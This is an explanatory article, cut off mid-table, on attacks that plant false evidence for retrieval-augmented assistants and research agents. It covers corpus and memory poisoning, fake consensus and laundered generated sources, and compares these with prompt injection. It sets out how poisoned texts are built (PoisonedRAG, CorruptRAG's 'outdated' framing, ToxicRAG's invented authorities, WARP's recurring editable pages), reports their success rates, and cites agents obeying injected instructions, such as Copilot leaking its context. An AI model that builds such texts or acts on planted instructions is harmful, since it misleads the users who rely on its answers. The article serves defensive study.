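# Belief manipulation attacks on retrieval-augmented and agentic AI: poisoned sources, fake consensus and laundered generated evidence

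## What does it mean for an AI system to be made to believe something false?

A belief manipulation attack is an attempt to make an AI system reach a false conclusion by controlling what it reads. The attacker plants text where the system will find it, such as on a web page, in a forum comment or in a shared folder, without altering the model itself. The text only has to look like evidence, whereas prompt injection, a related attack, uses text that the model obeys as a command. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) uses the term "evidence-level threats" for attacks of this kind on fact-checking systems. These attacks interfere with the evidence, or with its storage and ranking, before the system reaches a judgement.

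The attacks became possible when language models stopped answering from training alone. Many assistants now search the web or a company's files first and base their answer on what they find, so whoever writes those documents can influence the answer.

For example, a manufacturer's purchasing team might have such an assistant, which can read the company's supplier files and search the web. Before renewing a contract, a buyer asks it whether the supplier passed its last safety audit. The supplier failed, and the auditor's report in the files records the failure. Someone who wants the contract renewed would like the assistant to answer yes.

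### From a question to a cited answer

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name for a system with two stores of knowledge. One is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The other is the corpus, a body of text outside the model that people can inspect, extend or replace without retraining the model. The corpus may be a company's files or the open web.

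Before anyone asks a question, a typical system cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When the buyer types the question, a component called the retriever turns it into an embedding too, ranks the passages by how close they are to it, and selects the "top-k", where k is a small number that the designers choose. The system adds those k passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, often with citations.

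*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how consumer AI assistants usually search the web. The system rewrites the question into search terms, a search engine returns candidate pages, a reranker scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes the cited answer. The user sees that answer first, whereas an ordinary search engine would show a list of links to compare.

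The model receives only k passages from the corpus, so if the auditor's report ranks just below the cutoff, it has no effect on the answer. Passages are ranked mainly by how closely they match the question, and their truth doesn't affect the ranking unless a reranker tries to estimate credibility from outward signs. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that an attacker doesn't need to touch the model or the prompt the user sees, because there are enough places to interfere between the outside source and the answer.

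### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools and may keep memory between sessions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, contrast agents with standard RAG, which follows a fixed workflow with a single round of reasoning and has no tools beyond search and no working memory for the task. Agents choose their own next step over a long run of steps, and can change course when a search turns up something unexpected. A deep-research agent runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. Given the supplier question, it might work out who carried out the audit and under which standard, search for the result, read what comes back, search again to fill the gaps and write the buyer a memo.

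Each addition also gives false claims another way into the system. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) studies attackers who tamper with what a tool returns and leave the user's prompt untouched. An agent can also store a false conclusion for use in later sessions (a memory write), and that conclusion can remain in memory after the source page is gone. False claims can also pass from one agent to another. Anthropic describes its Research system as a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. In a system built that way, the agent that writes the report may see only another agent's notes on a page.

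Running more searches protects an agent against a single bad source less than one would expect, because dozens of differently worded searches can lead to the same few publicly editable pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran three open deep-research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) on 176 questions in 11 groups of related topics. Pages that anyone can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia entries, made up 17–23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and a small number of those pages came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons.

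### Belief, judged from the outside

Here, a belief of an AI system is a claim that the system states as true or acts on. This definition relies on the system's outputs and stored records and assumes nothing about inner experience. The assistant believes that the supplier passed if it tells the buyer so, or if it marks the supplier as approved in the purchasing software, even if its written answer was full of caveats. An entry in its memory counts as a belief once the assistant bases an answer or action on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. They call it "operational rather than philosophical" and treat beliefs as commitments that a system stores, updates, queries and lets influence what it does next.

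The narrow definition avoids the unsettled dispute over whether language models have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that models may plausibly have credences, meaning degrees of confidence in a proposition, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual experiments may fail to measure them. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan ties belief to behaviour and finds the word misleading for a bare model that only predicts the next piece of text. He thinks the need for caution lessens as engineers add abilities such as retrieving web pages or running code. He still withholds the word in its full sense from a simple chatbot, which cannot go and look whether a pot is full of water. An attack on the purchasing assistant can do damage even if both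 positions are wrong, because the contract still goes through.

A behavioural definition would be of little use, though, if a system's statements told us nothing about its later decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three fields (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments). For every case they put 16 requests to the model, some asking how probable a fact was and others asking for a decision or offering a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the degree of belief in that fact. For a yes-or-no decision a, the model reads:

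logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. α and β are constants fitted for each kind of request. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. A single number per case could not predict a model's responses if they were inconsistent with one another.

For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power. What a strong current model states is therefore a fair guide to what it will do, so an experimenter who plants a document and reads the answers learns something about how the model will act. However, the tests covered only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, and the results may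 not hold as well for a long agent run with tools and memory. Smolin and Wilder also grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models hold beliefs.

By the same outward test, an organisation believes a claim when the claim is in its records and its staff act on it. If the buyer copies the assistant's "yes" into the supplier register and a colleague places an order based on that entry, the company believes that the supplier passed. This is true even though the auditor's report is still in its files and the colleague never saw the planted text.

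### Five routes to the wrong answer about the audit

- The supplier uploads a poisoned document, a text written or altered so that a system that reads it reaches the attacker's conclusion, and the retriever ranks it above the auditor's report.
- Trade blogs and forum posts that all come from one author report a pass, and the assistant treats this fake consensus as several independent confirmations.
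- During an earlier task the agent stored a note that the audit had gone well, and months later it answers from the note without opening the file.
- The agent reads the auditor's report together with a rebuttal that the supplier planted, and the summary that reaches the buyer leaves out the failure.
- A language model writes a supplier profile that includes the false pass, a website publishes it without any mark of its origin, and the assistant later cites it as an independent source, which completes a case of evidence laundering.

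Google DeepMind researchers have classified a wider range of attacks that use hostile content against agents. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, they group the attacks by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, whole networks of agents, or the human supervisor. The five routes above mostly target reasoning and memory, and the last step, from the summary to the buyer, targets the supervisor.

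### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

An attacker can attempt such an attack with very little access. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the ordinary functions of a public site to add one comment to an existing discussion or edit one wiki page, and who has no control over the search engine or the model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker can add one document for each targeted question but cannot change or delete anything else in the corpus. It leaves open whether a given deployment would let an outsider add even that, and Zhang and colleagues regard such access as often unrealistic for private or curated collections. That objection is stronger for an archive maintained by one librarian than for the purchasing team, whose suppliers routinely send in their own certificates.

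Other attackers can place several texts. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that the attacker can add a number of passages, tiny relative to the corpus, that support one another on the same wrong answer. Placing such passages on the open web is cheap. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms connected to the sites that AI search engines cite, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. In a single trial purchase, they paid a marketing vendor $14 and got 13 public posts about an invented research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes. The extra pages make it look as if independent sources agree, which *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) treats as a separate attack mode.

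Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary much more than assumptions about access. *GuardRAG* assumes the attacker knows the users' questions and the inner workings of the retriever, but not those of the model that writes the answer. The *ToxicRAG* attacker knows the question and the desired answer but nothing about the retriever or the model. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker inserts one document without knowing the questions or even their topics. It is common in this research for the attacker not to know the exact question. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classify, 31 aim at a general effect, such as swaying answers to future questions that the attacker cannot foresee or drawing out unknown documents. A dishonest supplier is better placed than most of these hypothetical attackers, because it can expect every customer to ask about the audit.

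As to goals, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) separates targeted attacks, which steer the system to a set response on a chosen question or topic, from untargeted ones, which make it less reliable across the board. A false "yes" on the audit is a targeted result. So is promotion: Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) recounts how a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Xu and colleagues add refusal, where the planted text leads the system to decline a legitimate question. An attacker may also settle for doubt. If the buyer renews contracts by default, "the sources disagree" serves the supplier nearly as well as "passed". (Xu and colleagues count theft of private documents as a further goal, but a leak requires no false belief.)

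The attacker's goal also determines what counts as success, so published figures are hard to compare. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. In *ToxicRAG*, an attack succeeds if the system adopts a specific wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system's report cites the altered page and mentions the promoted name, even if the same paragraph recommends real alternatives. A 40% success rate is therefore more serious on the first measure than on the second.

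### Honest mistakes and altered training

False claims can follow the same path without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, which Zhang and colleagues trace to an 11-year-old Reddit joke that was not written with an AI system in mind. In the purchasing example, a page that truthfully records a pass from three years ago could produce the same wrong "yes" as a forged certificate. It is an attack only if someone placed or shaped the text to bring about the false conclusion, and the answer alone seldom shows whether anyone did. In both cases, the buyer's remedy may be to check the date and the source. For anyone counting attacks, though, a wrong answer that cites a bad page is weak evidence of intent. Intent also matters because an attacker can rewrite the text after a failed attempt, while a stale page stays as it is.

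In training-data poisoning, the attacker gets text into the material from which developers train a model, and so changes the model's parameters. The false claim is then present wherever the model is used, including by people who never switch on search. A planted document in a corpus affects only systems that read from that corpus, and only when the retriever selects it. Work by Smolin and Wilder illustrates the difference in behaviour. Copies of one model share much of what training put into the parameters, but each copy can form its own view from the text in its context. When Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 the same case many times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from the reasoning that the particular copy had already written, with no change to its parameters.

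False claims in a corpus and in a model's parameters also require different repairs. The owner of a corpus can delete a bad document, though copies of the claim may survive in an agent's memory or in the company's register, while a claim in the parameters may require further training. Studies of planted evidence therefore usually exclude attacks on the parameters. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) excludes any attack that needs fine-tuning or altered weights, and Liu and colleagues exclude training-data poisoning. The distinction is not always clear. Xu and colleagues include attacks that tamper with the retriever's training so that a hidden trigger pulls the attacker's passages to the top, which changes a model, but not the one that writes the answer. One web page can also be both planted evidence and poisoned training data, if an assistant retrieves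 it this year and a developer collects it to train the next assistant.

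## How does planting a false claim differ from planting an instruction?

Suppose the supplier who failed the audit can add one PDF to the purchasing team's files. The supplier could include a line ordering the assistant to report a pass whatever the other files show, or could forge a certificate that records a pass. In either case, the assistant may tell the buyer that the supplier passed. The planted line works only if the assistant obeys an outsider and abandons the buyer's task. The forged certificate works while the assistant does that task properly, by searching the files and reporting what it finds.

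Prompt injection makes a model treat data as a command, while belief manipulation corrupts the evidence and leaves the commands alone. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the supplier had in fact passed. The certificate's claim would then be true and would mislead nobody. The planted instruction would still be improper, because a supplier has no authority to give orders to its customer's software, even orders that produce the right answer.

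| | Prompt injection | Belief manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker plants | An order to the model | A claim that looks like evidence |
| Which rule it breaks | Only authorised people give the model orders | Evidence should be genuine and come from where it appears to come from |
| What the log shows | Often a step that nobody asked for, such as an email to a stranger | The normal steps of the task, often with a citation |
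| How long the effect lasts | Usually while the order is in the model's input | While the claim stays in the corpus, in memory or in the organisation's records |
| Which defence applies | Ranking, marking or detecting instructions; limits on tools | Checking sources, comparing independent evidence, recording provenance |

The rows on the log and on duration describe tendencies, and both have exceptions. An injected instruction that asks only for a flattering summary leaves no odd step in the log, and an instruction in a stored document can take effect every time the retriever selects that document. *AI Agent Traps*, the Google DeepMind classification by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes instructions hidden in a page as transient and contrasts them with poisoned corpora and memories, whose influence carries over to other sessions and users.

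### A short history of prompt injection

Franklin and colleagues liken the theft of data through an agent to the "confused deputy", a problem Hardy described in 1988, in which one program tricks another into misusing its authority. An attacker can trick a language model this way with ordinary sentences, either by entering the instruction into the model's input (direct prompt injection) or by placing it in content that the system fetches (indirect prompt injection).

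Xu and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with establishing the indirect route. This route became more dangerous as developers gave models access to private data and tools. In a 2025 case study that Franklin and colleagues cite, a single crafted email led Microsoft's M365 Copilot to send its entire privileged context to an attacker-controlled Teams address.

Attackers often hide planted instructions from human readers, for example in HTML comments, in text that matches the background colour or in the pixels of an image. A forged certificate can be left in plain view, because the forger wants people to read it too. A scanner can therefore look for hidden text as a sign of a planted instruction, but a false claim need not contain any.

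Models still obey some injected instructions. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* measured how often such instructions diverted six models from web tasks such as managing email. They succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

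### Why defences against instructions miss a false statement

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in a fetched document. This instruction hierarchy determines which instruction the model should follow when instructions conflict, but it doesn't help the model decide which of two conflicting audit reports to believe. Training the model to disregard fetched text altogether would defeat the purpose of fetching it.

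Another technique, spotlighting, marks fetched text so that the model can recognise it as data. The forged certificate is data, so spotlighting marks it correctly, but the assistant still uses it as evidence. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) built an attack on citations that contains no instruction, and notes that neither spotlighting nor an instruction hierarchy defends against such attacks.

Filters that look for commands have the same gap. Microsoft lists filters for known injection patterns among Copilot's protections, and advises security teams to search links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". A forged audit certificate with a company name, a date and a result may contain none of these words. A filter that flagged any statement that a supplier had passed an audit would catch the forgery, but it would also flag every valid certificate.

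Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about RAG in general: injection detection and model alignment can reduce harm once a document reaches the model, but neither alone prevents corpus poisoning. Their survey also suggests that researchers have given the corpus little protection. They classify 42 attack papers as mainly about planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defence papers as mainly about the integrity and provenance of the corpus. The actual gap is smaller, because some of the other defences try to remove or outweigh poisoned passages after retrieval.

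A more ambitious approach changes the system around the model. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025, which *APPA* (2026) summarises as separating control from data. Fetched content can then supply values for the steps of a task but cannot choose the steps. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL also records each value's origin and who may receive it, and uses that record to enforce a policy for each tool.

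An idealised version shows where this protection stops. Let q be the buyer's question and D the documents that the system fetches. The system makes a plan P(q) from the question alone and then computes the answer:

A = f(P(q), D)

An instruction planted in D cannot change the plan, because P does not depend on D. But the answer must depend on D for the buyer to learn anything from the files. For the audit question, the plan might be to find the latest audit record, extract the result and show it to the buyer. The forged certificate supplies "passed" as the result. The plan allows every step and no private data leaks, but the buyer still gets a wrong answer. An attack that changes only the text of an answer can therefore succeed without breaking the separation between control and data.

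Proving more about such a system would not close this gap. One strong guarantee in classical computer security is noninterference, which means that changing untrusted inputs does not change trusted outputs. *GIF* (2026) argues that noninterference is too strong a requirement for agents built on language models, since any token (a word or piece of a word) may weakly affect any later one. It is also the wrong requirement for a question about an audit, because the answer should change when the auditor files a new report.

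### Mixed cases

Some planted text contains both an instruction and a claim. Microsoft found companies using web buttons to ask AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources. This request is an instruction that the person clicking the button doesn't knowingly give. If the assistant obeys, its memory will contain the claim that the company is trustworthy. When a buyer asks for a supplier a month later, the assistant may rely on that claim while following only the buyer's instructions.

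The attack starts as a prompt injection and leaves a false belief in the agent's memory. An injection filter could block the request to remember the claim, but once the claim is in memory, someone has to find and delete it. Microsoft's definition of memory poisoning covers both injected instructions and injected "facts". If the agent had read a flattering page and stored the same statement without being asked to remember it, the attack would have involved no injection.

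A claim can also contain a recommendation. For example, a planted trade article might say that experts advise customers to renew their contracts with the supplier. An assistant that tells the buyer about this advice is treating it as evidence, possibly bad evidence, while one that renews the contract when the buyer only asked for information is treating it as an order. The wording alone does not determine which attack has taken place, because different models may respond to the same sentence in different ways.

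Developers also cannot simply forbid a model to follow instructions in fetched text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may legitimately need to follow external documentation. An engineer who asks an agent to install a program according to its manual has authorised it to carry out the manual's steps. If an attacker changes one of those steps, the altered step is still worded as a command, but the attack resembles planting a false claim, because the agent has permission to follow the manual and the manual is now wrong about how to install the program.

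The consequences are most serious when a false fact triggers an action. Suppose the company has told its agent to automatically renew the contract of any supplier that passes an audit. The forged certificate then leads to a signed contract, although it contains no instruction and does not mention renewal. This is belief manipulation because the agent correctly applied the company's own rule to a false fact, but it may do as much damage as a successful prompt injection.

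Some of the system-level defences do help here. They use information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go and what it can influence. *SPA* describes the principle, which goes back to Biba's work on integrity, that less trustworthy data should not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs. The company could label every file from a supplier as low-trust and require a high-trust source for renewals. The agent could then no longer renew a contract based on the forged certificate. The rule stops instructions and false claims equally well because it depends on where the text came from and doesn't require classifying the sentence.

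However, the same rule blocks a valid certificate. Labels also spread because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, current systems can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of every source it combines. An agent that has read one low-trust page may therefore be unable to take any protected action afterwards, even one unrelated to the page. *APPA* calls this stranding the agent and proposes ways to recover, including a confined side branch where the agent can inspect untrusted data without contaminating its main context.

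A company can relax the restriction through what *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls endorsement, a policy decision that lets lower-trust data influence a protected decision. But whoever endorses the certificate has to judge whether it is good enough evidence, and the label was supposed to save the agent from making that judgment. Labels also describe a claim's source rather than its truth. If a colleague copies the false result into the company's own supplier register, it may get a high-trust label.

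### Is there really a line between the two?

There is some reason to doubt that language models treat claims and instructions differently. A conventional program can keep its instructions separate from its data, but a language model receives the developer's rules, the buyer's question and the supplier's PDF as a single stream of tokens, all of which can affect what it writes next. *GIF* describes how an attacker's content can become a source of instructions "rather than mere data". On this view, orders and claims are both text that influences the output. A sufficiently alarming claim, such as a notice that a bank account has closed and payments must go elsewhere, may change what an agent does as reliably as an order would.

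Attackers' practice partly supports this view. The TRAP benchmark studies injected instructions that use persuasion techniques, and found that small changes to the interface or context often doubled their success. Such injections work partly by making the instruction seem reasonable, which is also how a false claim works.

The doubt is justified as a description of how models work, but the distinction is still useful. A model that never obeyed instructions in fetched documents would ignore the planted order every time, but the forged certificate would work as well as before. Human organisations are already in roughly this position. An accounts clerk knows that an invoice has no authority over the company, yet fraudsters still get paid with forged invoices. A system that could tell true statements from false ones but obeyed any order it read would reject the certificate and follow the planted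 order.

Defending against false claims or planted instructions doesn't stop the other attack, so the two need different remedies even if no one can draw a sharp line between them inside the model. Franklin and colleagues propose filters that assess a source's credibility before its content reaches the agent, and scanners that look for hidden instructions in what the agent has read. A purchasing assistant needs both, since a supplier can put a forged result and an instruction in the same PDF.

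### How two classifications sort these attacks

*AI Agent Traps* classifies attacks by what they target, and its classes roughly match the distinction between planted instructions and planted claims. Hidden commands fall mainly under "content injection", and explicit commands in external content under "behavioural control". "Semantic manipulation" corrupts an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands", for example through slanted or authoritative wording. RAG knowledge poisoning, in which the attacker plants fabricated statements in a corpus, falls under "cognitive state", along with attacks on memory.

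Semantic manipulation does not correspond exactly to planting false claims, because one of its three types wraps a malicious instruction in a harmless-looking frame, such as a security drill, to get it past a model that checks the agent's work. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes can overlap and that researchers have studied some far more than others. The Decoder quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper calls attacks on groups of agents and on human supervisors "more theoretical".

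MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS sorts techniques mostly by what the attacker does and gives each one a number that security teams can use in incident reports. These are the closest matches between the two classifications:

| Attack | *AI Agent Traps* | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Order hidden in a web page | Content injection | AML.T0051, prompt injection |
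| False statement in a corpus | Cognitive state: RAG knowledge poisoning | AML.T0070, RAG poisoning |
| Slanted wording in a source | Semantic manipulation: biased phrasing | AML.T0066, retrieval content crafting |
| False entry in an agent's memory | Cognitive state: latent memory poisoning | AML.T0080.000, context poisoning: memory |
| False answer credited to a trusted source | No separate class | AML.T0067.000, citations |

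Several ATLAS entries cover both false claims and instructions. The entry for RAG poisoning includes content with false or misleading information and content with injected instructions. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers both in material that an agent's tools retrieve.

Other entries focus more on instructions. AML.T0080 describes an attacker who prompts a model to add instructions or preferences to its memory, and the sub-technique for memory lists direct and indirect prompt injection as the methods. An agent that saves a false audit result from a document without being told to ends up with the same effect through a different method. Microsoft classified the "remember" requests under both AML.T0080 and AML.T0051.

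The entry on citations, AML.T0067.000, lists three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation of data the attacker supplied. A forged certificate that the assistant cites accurately is an example of the third. The broader technique, AML.T0067, assumes that the attacker manipulates the response through prompts, but Guo's attack uses no instruction.

If a security team investigating an incident records only "AML.T0070", a colleague who reads the report cannot tell whether to search the files for a hidden order or check the facts in them. The team also has to record whether the planted text gave an order, made a false claim or did both.

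## How can one or a few documents change an answer?

Once the supplier's forged certificate is in the purchasing team's files, two things have to happen for it to change the buyer's answer. The retriever has to rank it among the few passages it passes to the model, and the model has to answer from the certificate, even if the auditor's report is also among those passages. Many texts would meet only one of these conditions. A page that repeated the buyer's question word for word would rank high but contain no answer, while a persuasive article about the supplier's safety culture might never come up in a search for audit results.

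### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, put the two conditions into symbols and built an attack around them. Let Q be the question, R the answer the attacker wants, D the corpus and Γ the set of planted texts. E(Q; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k texts that the retriever selects for Q once the planted texts are in the corpus. A planted text P should then satisfy:

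Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

Generation: LLM(Q; {P}) = R

The generation condition requires the model to answer R when P is the only text it reads. In a real attack, P will usually appear beside other documents, but an attacker who can't see the corpus can't test P with them. Testing P alone is easy and works with any language model. Zou and colleagues assume that a text which produces R alone is also more likely to produce it alongside other documents. This rule of thumb becomes much less reliable when the other documents are correct.

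Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet, so the attack builds P from two pieces, S for retrieval and I for generation. GPT-4 writes I, a false passage of about 30 words, and rewrites it if a model given the passage doesn't answer R. One to three attempts were enough on average. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses Q itself as S, because no other text is more similar to Q. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead adjust the wording of S to bring P's embedding closer to Q's.

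### PoisonedRAG: five texts per question

The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three public collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain 2.7 and 5.2 million Wikipedia texts, and MS-MARCO contains 8.8 million web texts. The attacker planted five texts for each question, and the retriever passed the top five results to the model. Eight models were tested: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. All are far less capable than the models of 2026. When the attacker used the question itself as S, the attack succeeded in 88–99% of trials, depending on the model and the collection. Knowing the retriever's parameters raised the success rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

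The attacker planted five texts among millions, but the model read only the five ranked highest. Planted texts filled 96% of those places on Natural Questions, all of them on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO, so in most trials the model read almost nothing else. The experiment shows how easily an attacker can take over the top of a ranking, but it provides little evidence about how a model weighs a false document against a true one.

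The comparisons with simpler attacks are more informative, because they separate the two conditions. These are the results for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions:

| What the attacker planted | Share of the five places filled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Meaningless text tuned to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
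| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Texts that met only one condition almost always failed, except for the false passage alone, which the retriever often found anyway because a passage that answers a question tends to resemble the question. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time. Someone who publishes a clear false answer to a common question may therefore need no special technique to get it retrieved.

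### Cutting the number to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five texts per question takes more resources and is easier to detect. It also guarantees that the planted texts are in the majority. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five texts for each of 50 ordinary questions, and for most questions it rated fewer than three as relevant. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate fell to 52–83% on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo.

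Their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 84–98% on the same four models with one text. The text mentions the documents that give the correct answer, calls them outdated, and claims that recent data support the attacker's answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites these claims as a short passage of background knowledge meant to mislead the system on related questions too. The supplier could do the same with a letter that admits the failed audit but says a later inspection replaced its result.

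An idealised calculation shows why such a text can beat several correct documents. Suppose n documents give the correct answer C. Let o be the odds of R against C before the reader sees any document. Each correct document divides those odds by r, which measures how much more likely the document is to say C if C is true now than if R is. The planted text multiplies the odds by λ:

odds(R : C) = o · λ / rⁿ

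If r is 3, four correct documents divide the odds by 81, and an ordinary false statement would need to be very convincing to make up for that. But if the planted text says that the answer changed from C to R after the other documents were written, those documents would say C whether or not the change took place. They can't help the reader decide whether it did, so r falls to about 1, and rⁿ stays near 1 however many correct documents there are. For example, the auditor's report and four copies of it are all consistent with the supplier passing a later inspection.

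This leaves λ, the reader's reason to believe that anything changed. CorruptRAG's text asserts a change without other evidence, and these models usually accepted the assertion. A model that treats newer information as better is often right, since replacing stale knowledge is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

One of the defence tests fits this account, though it doesn't prove that a model reasons this way. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini more correct documents on Natural Questions, the success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG, which only asserts the false answer, fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell from 97% to 80%. Raising the number of fetched texts from 5 to 30 made little difference to CorruptRAG. A correct document therefore has to address the claim of an update, which documents written before the attack cannot do.

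CorruptRAG's texts contain no instructions to the model, and defences against injected instructions did little to stop them. A detector that caught 95% of prompt injections on Natural Questions flagged only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

### Adding reasons and authorities

Later single-document attacks give the model more reason to believe the update, which amounts to raising λ. According to *ToxicRAG*, AuthChain supports the false answer with a fabricated chain of evidence and an appeal to authority. In ToxicRAG's own attack, from September 2026, the document first states the accepted answer, then recounts invented discoveries or policy changes that overturned it, and finally names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. The language model that wrote the document then answers the question from that document alone, and revises the text up to twice if its answer isn't the one the attacker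 wants.

*ToxicRAG* compared five attacks on four small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each attack had one document per question. Three of them also appear in the CorruptRAG experiments, which used the same question collections, so the rates can be set side by side:

| Attack with one document per question | Success in the CorruptRAG experiments (four GPT models) | Success in the ToxicRAG experiments (four models of 4–8 billion parameters) |
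|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, direct version | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85–97% | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | not tested | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | 61–91% |

ToxicRAG had the highest rate in 11 of its 12 combinations of model and question collection and tied in the other. The wide gap between the columns matters more than the ranking. The direct version of CorruptRAG worked at least 84% of the time in one laboratory and at most 58% in the other. The experiments used different models and retrievers, and they don't show which difference caused the gap. A success rate for one of these attacks therefore can't be assumed to hold for another system.

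The ToxicRAG set-up made planted documents unusually easy to retrieve. For Natural Questions, the index held the 100 planted documents and only 115–127 genuine passages, so nearly half of it was planted. The MS-MARCO index was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages. There, a planted document of any kind reached the top five for only 66% of questions, and ToxicRAG's success rate dropped to 61–63%. Each rate comes from a single run, and the attacks may not all have been tested on the same 100 questions.

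It remains unclear which part of the story changes the answer. Varying the number of endorsing institutions requested from 5 to 25 made little difference, and most documents were effective without revision, but no test removed the institutions or the invented events entirely. The results do show that a high rank is not enough to change an answer. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more on every model.

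### One comment on a page that agents keep finding

The attacks described so far all add a document written for a known question. This is harder against a deep-research agent, because the agent generates its own search terms and the attacker must compete with the whole web. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech (a different group from Zhang, Chen and colleagues) avoid this problem by adding text to a page that agents already find. In their attack, WARP, the attacker identifies an editable page that comes up for many questions on a topic, writes a short passage promoting something, and posts it there as a comment or an edit.

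They measure a page's value to the attacker by its recurrence. For a set Q of related questions, let R(q) be the pages that an agent retrieves for question q. The recurrence of page u is:

ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)], summed over every q in Q

The term 1[u ∈ R(q)] equals 1 if the agent retrieves the page for that question and 0 if it doesn't, so ρ is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves it. The YouTube video that OmniThink fetched for all 11 questions in its group had a recurrence of 1. The 176 questions were grouped into 11 topic clusters, and each of the three agents retrieved at least one editable page more than once in at least 10 of them. STORM, which searches most widely, gave an attacker the most recurring pages to choose from, with 163 compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink.

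Posting false recommendations on real forums would have misled real readers, so the Cornell Tech group simulated the edits. Their software, GEOSTORM, sits between the agent and the search engine. When a search returns the chosen page, GEOSTORM appends the planted passage to that page's text before the agent receives it. If the search doesn't return the page, the agent doesn't see the passage. The passages promoted invented products, services and restaurants, which made any mention in a report easy to trace. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports for all three agents.

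In the main test, the agent saw only the short snippet that a search engine displays under each link, about 25 words long, and the attacker added about 13 words to the snippet of a single page. The share of runs with each outcome was:

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the edited page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
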